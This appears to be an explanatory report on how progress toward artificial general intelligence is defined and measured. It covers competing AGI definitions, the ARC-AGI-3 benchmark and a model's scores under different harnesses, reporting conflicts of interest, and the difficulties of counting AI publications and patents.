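# Tracking Progress Toward General AI: What One Must Know About the Field and How Progress Is Measured

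## What counts as progress toward general AI?

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, such as reading, calculating, planning, remembering and learning something new. A chess program, by contrast, may beat every human player but can do nothing else. Researchers and companies agree on this rough sense of the term but use different definitions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that the field also has no generally accepted test. Measuring progress therefore requires choosing a specific goal, then deciding which observable quantities show movement toward it.

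Researchers wanted to build general AI before the term AGI existed. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 that machines would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026). The term caught on among researchers who thought their field had become too focused on single tasks such as chess.

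The definition of general AI has since become harder to meet in some ways and easier in others. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that after chess, Go and chatbots, the field changed the definition so that machines still fell short. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that the goal once included physical jobs such as making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics lagged behind computing, most of the field narrowed the goal to tasks done at a computer, and more recently to the economically valuable ones. Some of the apparent progress toward general AI therefore comes from narrowing the goal.

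Legislators, investors and AI companies make decisions that depend on how far off general AI is. Legislators must decide which systems a law covers, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that policies that mention AGI could apply differently under different definitions. Investors price companies on the promise of AGI. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pledges in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI and to start assisting it. The typical trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Nobody can keep such a pledge, or hold the company to it, without some estimate of how far off AGI is. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that whoever defines AGI also determines when people can announce its arrival. It is therefore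 worth checking what whoever proposes a definition stands to gain from it.

### Three kinds of definition

Many definitions compare AI with the human mind. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) quotes Google's definition, which is AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, requiring a system to match or exceed the cognitive versatility (breadth) and proficiency (depth) of a well-educated adult. A system that excels at mathematics but cannot retain what it learned yesterday falls short. Hendrycks and colleagues use this definition to score systems in ten areas of ability, and Burnell and colleagues propose a different list of ten.

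*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human cognition as the standard for general AI, arguing that it is not general in any meaningful way. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, denies that general intelligence exists at all. She told Scientific American that abilities trade off against each other, so that young children learn fast but plan badly. These objections challenge the word "general" more than the measurement of progress, because one can still list what people are able to do and test machines for it.

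OpenAI's Charter describes AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* separates this into two requirements, breadth across kinds of work and the autonomy to do it without a person directing every action. *Pathways to AGI* mentions leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied AGI to $100 billion in profit, and criticizes this definition for leaving open how the AI itself must generate the money.

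An AI system's economic value may not match the breadth of its mental abilities. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a generally intelligent system might be too expensive to run, while a narrow one for protein folding or drug discovery could have enormous economic impact. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their own definition, which describes human-level AI, does not directly predict automation.

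The remaining kind of definition concerns learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet treats skill as the output of intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. His measure takes into account what the system had built in at the start, how much experience it needed, and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. Suppose two people speak equally good Portuguese, one after six months of lessons and the other after ten years. On Chollet's measure the quick learner is more intelligent, unless she already spoke Spanish, in which case that head start has to be discounted. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI tests Chollet began, similarly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

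### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era", but at the same briefing he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society observes that neither man named a definition or a test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, responded that such announcements confuse the debate when nobody has established what the term means. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his view that Astra falls short of the conventional definitions.

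The most generous of these definitions of AGI comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, who told Musser that generality has nothing to do with the level of ability. A pocket calculator is narrow even though its ability is superhuman, and the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. By that standard, AGI arrived several years ago and Astra easily qualifies.

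Astra comes very close to meeting the learning definition of AGI, and on one test it does meet it. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions and counts the actions it needs to work out the rules and win. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of the levels. If the criterion for AGI is human efficiency in unfamiliar environments, and this test is sufficient proof of it, then AGI has arrived. ARC Prize does not draw that conclusion, because the environments have fixed rules and closed goals and the real world has neither. Chollet's own wording gives another reason for caution, since the count covers only actions inside the game, not everything the model took in during training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent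 system should not have to devour the entire Internet.

The case for Astra is weaker under the economic definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step workflows, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. These are the developer's own figures, and they are compared only with other models' scores, not with workers', so they cannot establish whether Astra outperforms people. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a system that does most valuable work better than humans do. The human-mind definition requires evidence across every area of ability, and AGI Society found that Astra had not been directly tested on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

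Aguilera Briones carried out a more systematic exercise of this sort on evidence from 2024 and 2025, before Astra existed. It tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human psychological testing or on learning, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One author chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the result illustrates the point but does not prove it. Still, Aguilera Briones seems right that the three best-known definitions in the set refer to three different quantities, rather than giving three estimates of the same one.

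Better evidence about machines will therefore not settle the argument by itself, and readers can check a claim that general AI has arrived only if it comes with a definition. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI that equals most human experts at most of the intellectual work that can be done on a computer. By that definition, it judges a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, to be "almost" AGI. Readers may dispute the verdict, but they can tell from the definition what evidence would count against it.

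### Four kinds of indicator

An indicator is any observable quantity that people take as a sign of progress. The indicators used for AI fall into four kinds, which are like four ways of judging a school: by its number of applicants and its budget, by the hours of teaching and the books it provides, by its exam results, or by what its former pupils achieve at work.

Measures of activity, such as papers published, people employed and money invested, show how much effort and attention a field attracts. They are often easy to collect and go back decades, but a field can be active without making progress, and a fashionable topic can produce papers as readily as a discovery can.

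Inputs are the resources that go into building a system, above all computing power and data. They are more closely tied to the result, since a developer who trains a model with ten times the computation usually expects a better one. But the link depends on how well the developer uses them. A more efficient method can produce the same ability with fewer resources, an advance that an observer who tracks only inputs would miss.

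Test performance is a system's score on set tasks. It is the first of the four that concerns what the system does. Most public claims about progress are based on it, including nearly everything people said about Astra.

Effects in use are the changes that result when people use a system, such as hours saved, jobs altered, scientific results, revenue and damage. Under the economic definition, they are the closest thing to direct evidence of progress. However, they appear late and depend on price, law and habit as well as ability. A system can have an ability that hardly anyone can afford to use. Science News reported Chollet's estimate that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, cost about $3,000 per puzzle in its less efficient setting.

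### From a number to general AI

None of these quantities is general AI, so drawing a conclusion about general AI from any of them takes two inferences. The first is from a result to an ability. When a learner passes her driving test, an observer concludes that she can drive, but this inference fails if she had memorised the examiner's route. The second is from that ability to a much wider one, as when the observer concludes that she is good with machinery of every kind. Passing the test again with fewer faults would not support this second inference.

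The dispute over Astra can be divided the same way. Part of it concerned whether the headline score reflected the model's ability to learn unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's refusal to speak of AGI concerned what that ability implies about the model's other abilities. Measures of activity and inputs, such as counts of papers or processors, are much less direct evidence of ability because they don't involve observing any system at work.

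A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A harness is the software around the model during the test: its instructions, tools, memory and permitted retries. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for the harness's help to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They would still test the whole system, because that is what people use and developers often do not disclose its parts. The harness can have a large effect on the score. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard harness, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison that set the higher figure directly against an older model's score, even though the older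 model was tested with the standard harness.

A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same tasks. A machine's score means little without that comparison, and the comparison depends on which people were tested, so a claim of "human level" performance is incomplete unless it specifies them. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it, so people who gave up do not make the baseline easier to beat. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same instructions and with the same tools as the machine.

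Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A mathematics exam made up of wordy problems also tests reading, so a slow reader who calculates well will do badly on it. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, raised a similar doubt about the original ARC-AGI puzzles, which present patterns of coloured squares. Earlier language models could solve similar puzzles when someone described the grids in words, so the test may have measured image recognition more than reasoning.

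Scores also differ in what calculations they support. Places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not whether the winner led by a second or a minute. Finishing times form an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which rise from "Emerging" through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman", are ordinal, and nobody can say whether the steps between them are equal. Benchmark percentages look like an interval scale but may not be one, since a ten-point gain on the easy questions need not represent the same improvement as a ten-point gain on the hardest. An ordinal scale is enough to rank two models, but the claim that progress has doubled in speed requires equal units. The type of scale therefore matters for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per model that the research organisation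 Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, calls get shorter and customers ring back. Similarly, AI developers use results on tests such as ARC-AGI to guide the development of their models, Science News reports. Working toward a test can build the ability it is meant to measure, so a high score is still evidence of that ability, but weaker evidence than the same score would have been before anyone was aiming at it. ARC Prize responds by releasing a harder benchmark as systems master the old one, and ARC-AGI-3 is the third. This keeps the test informative but makes progress harder to track over time, because scores on the new version do not continue the series from the old one.

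## What must an observer know about the field to judge an advance?

To judge an AI system's score of 62.7% on a test, an observer needs to know how the test works, what earlier systems scored, and how this system got its score. The observer also needs to know which problems nobody has solved, who else is working on them, and what the people announcing the result stand to gain.

GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 illustrates all of them. In March 2026 the best model scored about 0.5%. In September, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. Someone who knew only the lowest and highest of these scores would be partly right to conclude that AI went from failing at unfamiliar games to mastering them within six months, but would overestimate what Astra did and miss how the improvement happened.

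### How the test works

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and allows only a handful of actions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that outside knowledge would not help. They also ran programs that chose actions at random, to make sure nobody could pass the easy opening levels by luck.

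The score is not the percentage of games won. For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline *h* by the system's own number of actions *a*, and squares the result:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If people need 10 actions and the system needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more than early ones. The formula caps *h* / *a* at 1.15 so one lucky shortcut cannot make up for failures elsewhere.

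Astra's 62.7% could therefore mean that it finished every level with about a quarter more actions than people needed, or that it finished fewer levels more efficiently. The March average of 0.5% does show that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, left most levels unfinished. ARC Prize planned to stop models at five times the human number of actions, so any level they finished would earn roughly 4% or more. The scores do not support calling Astra 125 times as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, though a reader who did not know the formula might do so.

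ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is also easy to misread. ARC Prize tried each game on ten people and kept only the games that at least two of them could finish. This means that each game can be solved by some people, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 62.7% may therefore be above the average person's score, although it comes from different games and OpenAI benefits from a low estimate of human performance.

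ARC Prize divides the games into 25 public ones, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for its competition. Scores on the public games are weak evidence of learning, since ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. A week before Astra came out, *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported a perfect score for an agent running on GPT-5.6. A small Gemini model then scored 96.4% using manuals the GPT-5.6 agent had written.

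Even the relative difficulty of the games is unclear. The foundation's paper calls the public games easier than the private ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy calls the public games harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which fits the paper's account.

### What earlier systems could do

The 0.5% in March was the best score by a general-purpose model, but a much simpler program had done better on an early version of the test. In a 2025 preview competition, a small neural network called StochasticGoose scored 12.58% on three hidden games by learning which actions were likely to change the screen. The games were different, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that the March models were bad even at systematic trial and error.

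General-purpose models had also improved a great deal before Astra. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 30.2%, according to The Next Web. Astra roughly doubled the best earlier score, which is a large advance, but an observer who knew only the March figure would mistakenly credit Astra alone with six months of work by several companies.

The list of earlier scores was also incomplete. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out at the launch that Claude Fable 5, one of Astra's main rivals, had no published ARC-AGI-3 result. Astra had the best score of the models ARC Prize had tested, but it may not have been the best model at this kind of task.

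Results on other tests help show how broad an advance is. The Next Web reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Astra improved on some of the company's tests and got worse on others, including scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. An observer who looked only at ARC-AGI-3 would expect similar gains on other tests.

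### How the system got its score

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. In July, OpenAI examined how ARC Prize's harness had handled GPT-5.6 Sol. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and short notes. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A person in this position would have to reread a logbook before every move, without remembering why they had made the earlier ones.

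OpenAI then let the model keep its reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI argues that this setup is the fairer test because its own products use the same settings. ARC Prize argues that a minimal harness allows like-for-like comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

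The standard harness is better for comparing models from different developers, while the Provider Adapter is better for comparing a model with people, since the human testers remembered what they had been thinking. Astra was using the Provider Adapter, not the standard harness, when it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels.

| System | Games | Harness | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
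| Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | ARC Prize's minimal setup | 0.50% | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% | The Next Web |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's settings | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% | The Next Web |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

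Astra far outscored Sol under both kinds of harness, so better memory cannot explain the whole advance.

A harness can also contain the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of another game but stayed at 0.0% on a different one. ARC Prize concluded that such results partly measure the ingenuity of the people who built the harness. The Provider Adapter is less open to this objection because its features were available to any developer and are not specific to these games.

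An observer must also know how much a score cost to get. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on the run that scored 62.7% and $18,817 on the one that scored 99.9%, or about $475 and $342 for each of the 55 games. A human tester cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses, so Astra matched people in the number of actions but not in price. The harness also affects the price. In *Continual Harness*, Karten ran the same model in two harnesses and got 20.54% for $774 with one and 8.25% for $5,674 with the other.

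Small differences between scores may not mean anything. ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once rather than average several runs. With the Provider Adapter, Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort ranged from 96.7% to the well-known 99.9%, and the highest effort did not give the highest score.

An observer will find it hardest to learn what the model practised on. Keeping the test questions secret prevents a model from memorising them, but not from training on millions of similar ones. ARC Prize believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number codes for colours, which the instructions had not mentioned. ARC Prize made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, so practising on the public games should help less. An observer still cannot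 tell from the score alone how much similar training Astra had. The score is strong evidence that Astra can learn games of this kind, but weaker evidence that it can learn anything new.

### Which problems remain unsolved

Observers who do not know what AI still cannot do may think its latest success overcame the last obstacle. Even ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI after AI learned to finish the games. Astra disproved that within six months. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and self-improvement.

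Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes another gap, in learning from repeated attempts. Epoch has AI systems play a long strategy board game repeatedly. They play reasonably well from the start but have hardly improved with practice. This does not contradict the ARC-AGI-3 results, because working out the rules during one game is different from getting better over many. Epoch's article appeared three weeks before Astra's launch, so Astra may do better. Astra's results on repeated play would show more about its ability to learn than another high score on ARC-AGI-3.

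Lists of unsolved problems go out of date quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, listed ARC-AGI-2 and the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath as tasks on which AI remained well below expert level. The same report gives a score of about 85% on ARC-AGI-2 for a Google model. By September, Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. Someone who relied on the RAND list five months after it came out would have missed this progress.

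### Who is working on what

Knowing who is working on a problem helps an observer tell an isolated success from a general trend. If only one company can do something, the ability may depend on a secret method or an unusual amount of money. If several companies can do it within months, the method is probably spreading. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness that helped Claude Opus 5 clear every level of ARC-AGI-3. A company could therefore get near-perfect results from another company's model, with enough help from the software around it.

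The lead also changes frequently, so an observer who assumes last month's leader is still ahead will often be wrong. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* describes a week in which Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index.

Before a few large companies dominated the field, researchers tried to list everyone who was building general AI. Seth Baum's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) drew on conference papers, a specialist journal, existing lists and web searches, and counted 45 projects in 30 countries. A 2020 update by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum counted 72 active projects in 37 countries. These surveys count a two-person project the same as a large laboratory, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean that general AI is closer.

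The 2017 survey was a fairly good guide to which organisations would matter. It listed OpenAI and DeepMind among the three largest projects, alongside the Human Brain Project, a European neuroscience programme. It was less useful for identifying important ideas. That year, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a paper about machine translation. An observer who followed only self-described AGI projects could easily have missed it. Any such list also misses organisations founded later, such as Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

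Important methods can also start outside the company that makes them famous. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper traces OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, to outside research on getting GPT-3 to write out its reasoning step by step. This way of using a model was later built into the model itself. ARC Prize expects the same to happen with the best ideas from today's harnesses, so research on harnesses may be an early sign of what the next models can do.

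### Who reports the result and with what interest

Companies benefit from good scores, and they choose which ones to publish. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. The ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in the draft sent to journalists and 99.99% in the published post. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave the innocent explanation that settings and grading often change until the last few hours before a launch. Readers can't check that explanation unless OpenAI says what it changed.

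Sarma and colleagues give two earlier examples of interests that affected a test. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but the contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's result. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation and submitted it to a public ranking, but released a different version. Neither case proves that the scores were false, but both show why it matters who paid for a test and whether the public can use the model that was tested.

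ARC Prize has interests too. It accepts donations from AI companies, and OpenAI's launch post quotes ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calling Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested. The foundation's policy gives donors no access to the private games and no control over publication, and requires staff with a stake in a company to stay out of decisions about it. A panel of three academics reviews its methods, but not each result. ARC Prize's actions are better evidence of its independence. It ran the tests itself, published the less flattering 62.7% beside the 99.9%, and declined to call Astra AGI.

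The same question applies to commentators. Jensen Huang's post announcing AGI also mentioned 400,000 of the processors that Nvidia sells. The Entrepreneur article criticises him for this and argues that companies mainly compete on the software around a model. Its author is building such software. Because of these interests, neither man's claim is independent evidence about Astra, though either could be correct.

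### Published lists of what to watch

Several authors have drawn up lists of what people should follow in AI. Sarma and colleagues propose five areas:

- reasoning on unfamiliar problems
- the share of AI research that AI does
- effects on productivity and the economy
- spending on computing power
- abilities that matter for national security, such as hacking

The RAND report connects each area to a question that experts disagree about. If AI takes over more AI research, for example, that bears on whether progress could suddenly speed up. It advises against treating any threshold as an automatic trigger for action, because AI has already passed many impressive milestones without much change in policy. RAND's researchers directed and checked the report, but language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it.

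Epoch's nine questions cover some of the same topics. Five are about whether AI can do whole jobs, carry out AI research, learn from repeated attempts and come up with new ideas, and whether it is improving in areas likely to have large economic effects. Another is about the gap between leading and trailing developers. The remaining three are about the causes of progress: why scores on different benchmarks rise together, how much thinking for longer helps, and whether training in one field improves performance in others. The answers affect how much anyone can infer from a single result. For example, if training on games improves performance only on games, Astra's score is weak evidence about its other abilities.

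Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, focus more on who should do the measuring. They want governments to monitor AI research, use and effects, partly by paying outside organisations to do it. They suggest, among other things, comparing countries' strengths by counting publications. They argue that unless governments have such information, companies can release harmful technology before governments have the means to respond. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and would require companies to report their systems' capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. It would also have governments track progress in other countries.

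RAND, Epoch and *The Closing Window* all emphasize AI that does AI research. RAND and Epoch also look for reasoning on unfamiliar problems and for effects on people's work. Epoch includes the gap between developers, which RAND's five areas leave out. Epoch leaves out investment in training and reports of accidents because it limits itself to questions that benchmarks can help answer. Whittlestone and Clark write about AI policy in general, so they do not specify which abilities would be signs of approaching general AI.

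These lists help people decide where to look more than they help them interpret a particular result. Someone using RAND's list would correctly count Astra's score as progress in reasoning on unfamiliar problems. But nothing in the five areas would prompt them to ask which harness produced it, although RAND warns elsewhere in its report that developers often use non-standard prompts. Epoch's question about longer thinking does lead to the harness and the cost. Surprisingly, with the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", far above its best result with the standard harness.

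## What do counts of AI publications show?

Papers are among the easiest signs of AI research to count, and Whittlestone and Clark suggested that governments use these counts to compare countries. The best-known figures come from the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). Its first edition, in 2017, measured the AI boom partly by job postings, new companies and the number of people contributing to open-source projects. Despite the boom, Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who helped write the report, thought general AI was still a long way off, according to MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn’t as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017).

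### How researchers identify AI papers

No database reliably marks every AI paper as one, so an analyst has to choose a filter. Two numbers describe how well it works. Precision is the share of the selected papers that really are about AI. Recall is the share of all real AI papers that the filter selects. Together they determine the total that the analyst reports:

reported papers = true AI papers × recall / precision

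Suppose researchers publish 100,000 AI papers in a year and the filter has 80% precision and 60% recall. It selects 60,000 AI papers and 15,000 papers on other subjects, so the analyst reports 75,000. The next year researchers again publish 100,000 AI papers, but more of them use the words the filter looks for, so recall rises to 75% while precision stays at 80%. The analyst now reports 93,750. AI research appears to have grown by 25%, although the number of AI papers has not changed.

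These numbers are realistic for the simplest filter, a keyword search. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tested a search that selected any paper with one of 104 English or 35 Chinese terms in its title or abstract. On arXiv, a public repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review, the search had 79% precision and 62% recall.

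Analysts can also identify AI papers by the subject categories that databases assign to journals and papers, but a paper that uses a neural network to read X-rays may be filed under medicine. *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (Lu, Tang and Zhou, 2023) compared the AI category of Web of Science, a large commercial database, with articles labelled by hand, and found that the category contained only about a third of the AI articles. A method that combined categories, keywords and a language model found 97% of them, and 92% of the articles it selected were about AI.

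A trained classifier learns to identify AI papers from examples. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020) took its examples from arXiv, where authors choose subject tags and editors review them. It counted a paper as AI if it had any of six tags, including machine learning, computer vision and robotics. The team trained SciBERT, a language model for scientific text, to predict from a paper's title and abstract whether it had one of these tags. On arXiv papers not used in training, the classifier had 83% precision and 85% recall, compared with 76% and 43% for an earlier keyword list. A later version reached 89% and 87%.

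The same study shows that the changing vocabulary in the worked example is a real problem. Its keyword list, written in 2019, worked best on papers from that year and steadily worse on older ones. If the list missed a larger share of older papers, counts based on it would exaggerate the field's growth. A classifier is easier to keep up to date because it can be retrained on newly tagged arXiv papers, but it also reproduces arXiv's definition of AI. Dunham and colleagues did not apply their classifier to 11 fields, including medicine and chemistry, because its training data contained few papers from them.

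The method used to identify AI papers can greatly change the results. Schoeberl and colleagues applied four methods to 72 million publications and got totals from 1.7 million to 2.7 million AI papers. Five million papers counted as AI under at least one method, but only about 595,000 did under all four. Two methods with almost identical totals shared just 56% of their papers. China's share ranged from 35% to 44% depending on the method, while the United States' share stayed at 13% or 14%.

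The AI Index has changed its own method several times:

| Edition | Data | Earliest figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CSET | 200,000 (2010) | almost 500,000 (2021) |
| 2024 | CSET, with new sources and method | 88,000 (2010) | 242,000 (2022) |
| 2026 | OpenAlex, computer science only | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) |

Counts of AI publications cannot be reliably compared across editions of Stanford HAI's AI Index. Comparing the last figure in the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) with the last one in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) would suggest that AI research had shrunk by almost half. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) warns in a footnote that its numbers "differ slightly" from the previous year's, but its figure for 2021 is about half the one in the 2023 edition. The growth rates in these two editions agree much better. From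 2010 to 2021, AI papers multiplied by about 2.5 according to one and 2.7 according to the other. Growth within a single edition is therefore more trustworthy than any total.

Some counts measure the use of AI rather than research on it. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) used a language model to pick out the sentences about methods in each abstract, and then to judge whether any of those methods involved AI. A biology paper that used AI to analyse images would count, even if it contributed nothing to AI itself. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that AI-related papers in the natural sciences grew by 26% in 2025, whereas the AI Index found that AI papers in computer science grew by 6.3% in 2024. Although the years differ, the gap suggests that AI is spreading into other fields faster than the field of AI is growing. That is evidence about AI's usefulness, but only indirect evidence about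 how close general AI is.

### The latest counts and the growth of capability

The 2026 AI Index counts 258,000 AI papers from 2024, about two and a half times as many as in 2013, or roughly 9% growth a year. They make up 41% of all computer science papers in OpenAlex, the open database the Index uses. Patent offices granted 131,121 AI patents in 2024, 8.2% more than in 2023 and 34 times as many as in 2010. Patent totals need the same care as paper totals, because the 2024 edition used a different source and counted about 62,000 grants for 2022. Combining the two editions would make grants appear to double in two years.

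Conferences matter more in AI than in most sciences, but their share of AI papers fell from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024, according to the 2026 AI Index. Valid submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, still rose 38%, from 15,671 in 2024 to 21,575 in 2025. Submissions measure how much researchers want to publish there, and a rejected paper may be resubmitted to a later conference and counted again. Attendance at the conferences that the AI Index follows reached about 101,000 in 2025, including online participants.

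AI capability has not risen in step with the number of papers. In 2024, while AI papers grew by 6.3%, the best-known scores of OpenAI's models on the original ARC-AGI puzzles went from 5% for GPT-4o to 75.7% for o3. The 2024 AI Index reports that in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, the total number of AI papers rose by 1.1%, conference papers by 30% and patents by 63%. Depending on the figure chosen, AI could have seemed to be stagnating, growing quickly or growing very quickly that year.

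Papers and test scores have no common unit, so nobody can convert one into the other. But if paper counts tracked capability closely, the two should speed up and slow down at similar times, perhaps with a delay, and nothing in these figures suggests that they do.

### A few papers matter far more than the rest

A count gives every paper the same weight, so the 2017 transformer paper adds no more to the total than a paper that nobody reads. Open-source AI projects also get uneven attention. GitHub, a site for sharing code, hosted about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, but only 207,000 had at least ten stars, the site's equivalent of a "like".

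Analysts can correct for this by counting citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. This gives more weight to influential work, but citations take years to accumulate. They also reflect habit and location. The AI Index finds that inventors in every country mostly cite domestic patents. A widely used dataset or a convenient survey of the literature may receive more citations than the original idea that made it useful.

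Citation counts can also mislead about which country leads. In 2024, China received 74% of AI patents and the United States received 12%. Yet US patents account for 52% of all citations to AI patents granted since 2010, compared with 30% for Chinese patents. This may partly reflect a difference in quality, but American patents are also older on average, since the US share of new grants was 43% as recently as 2015, and older patents have had more time to collect citations. A fair comparison would use patents of the same age.

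### Do larger fields change more slowly?

More papers might even slow a field's progress. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined about 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers. They found that as a field publishes more papers each year, citations concentrate on works that are already famous, the list of most-cited papers changes less, and new papers become less likely to join it. Chu and Evans suggest that readers with too many papers to read can only handle new ideas by relating them to well-known ones, so work that does not fit established ideas gets little attention.

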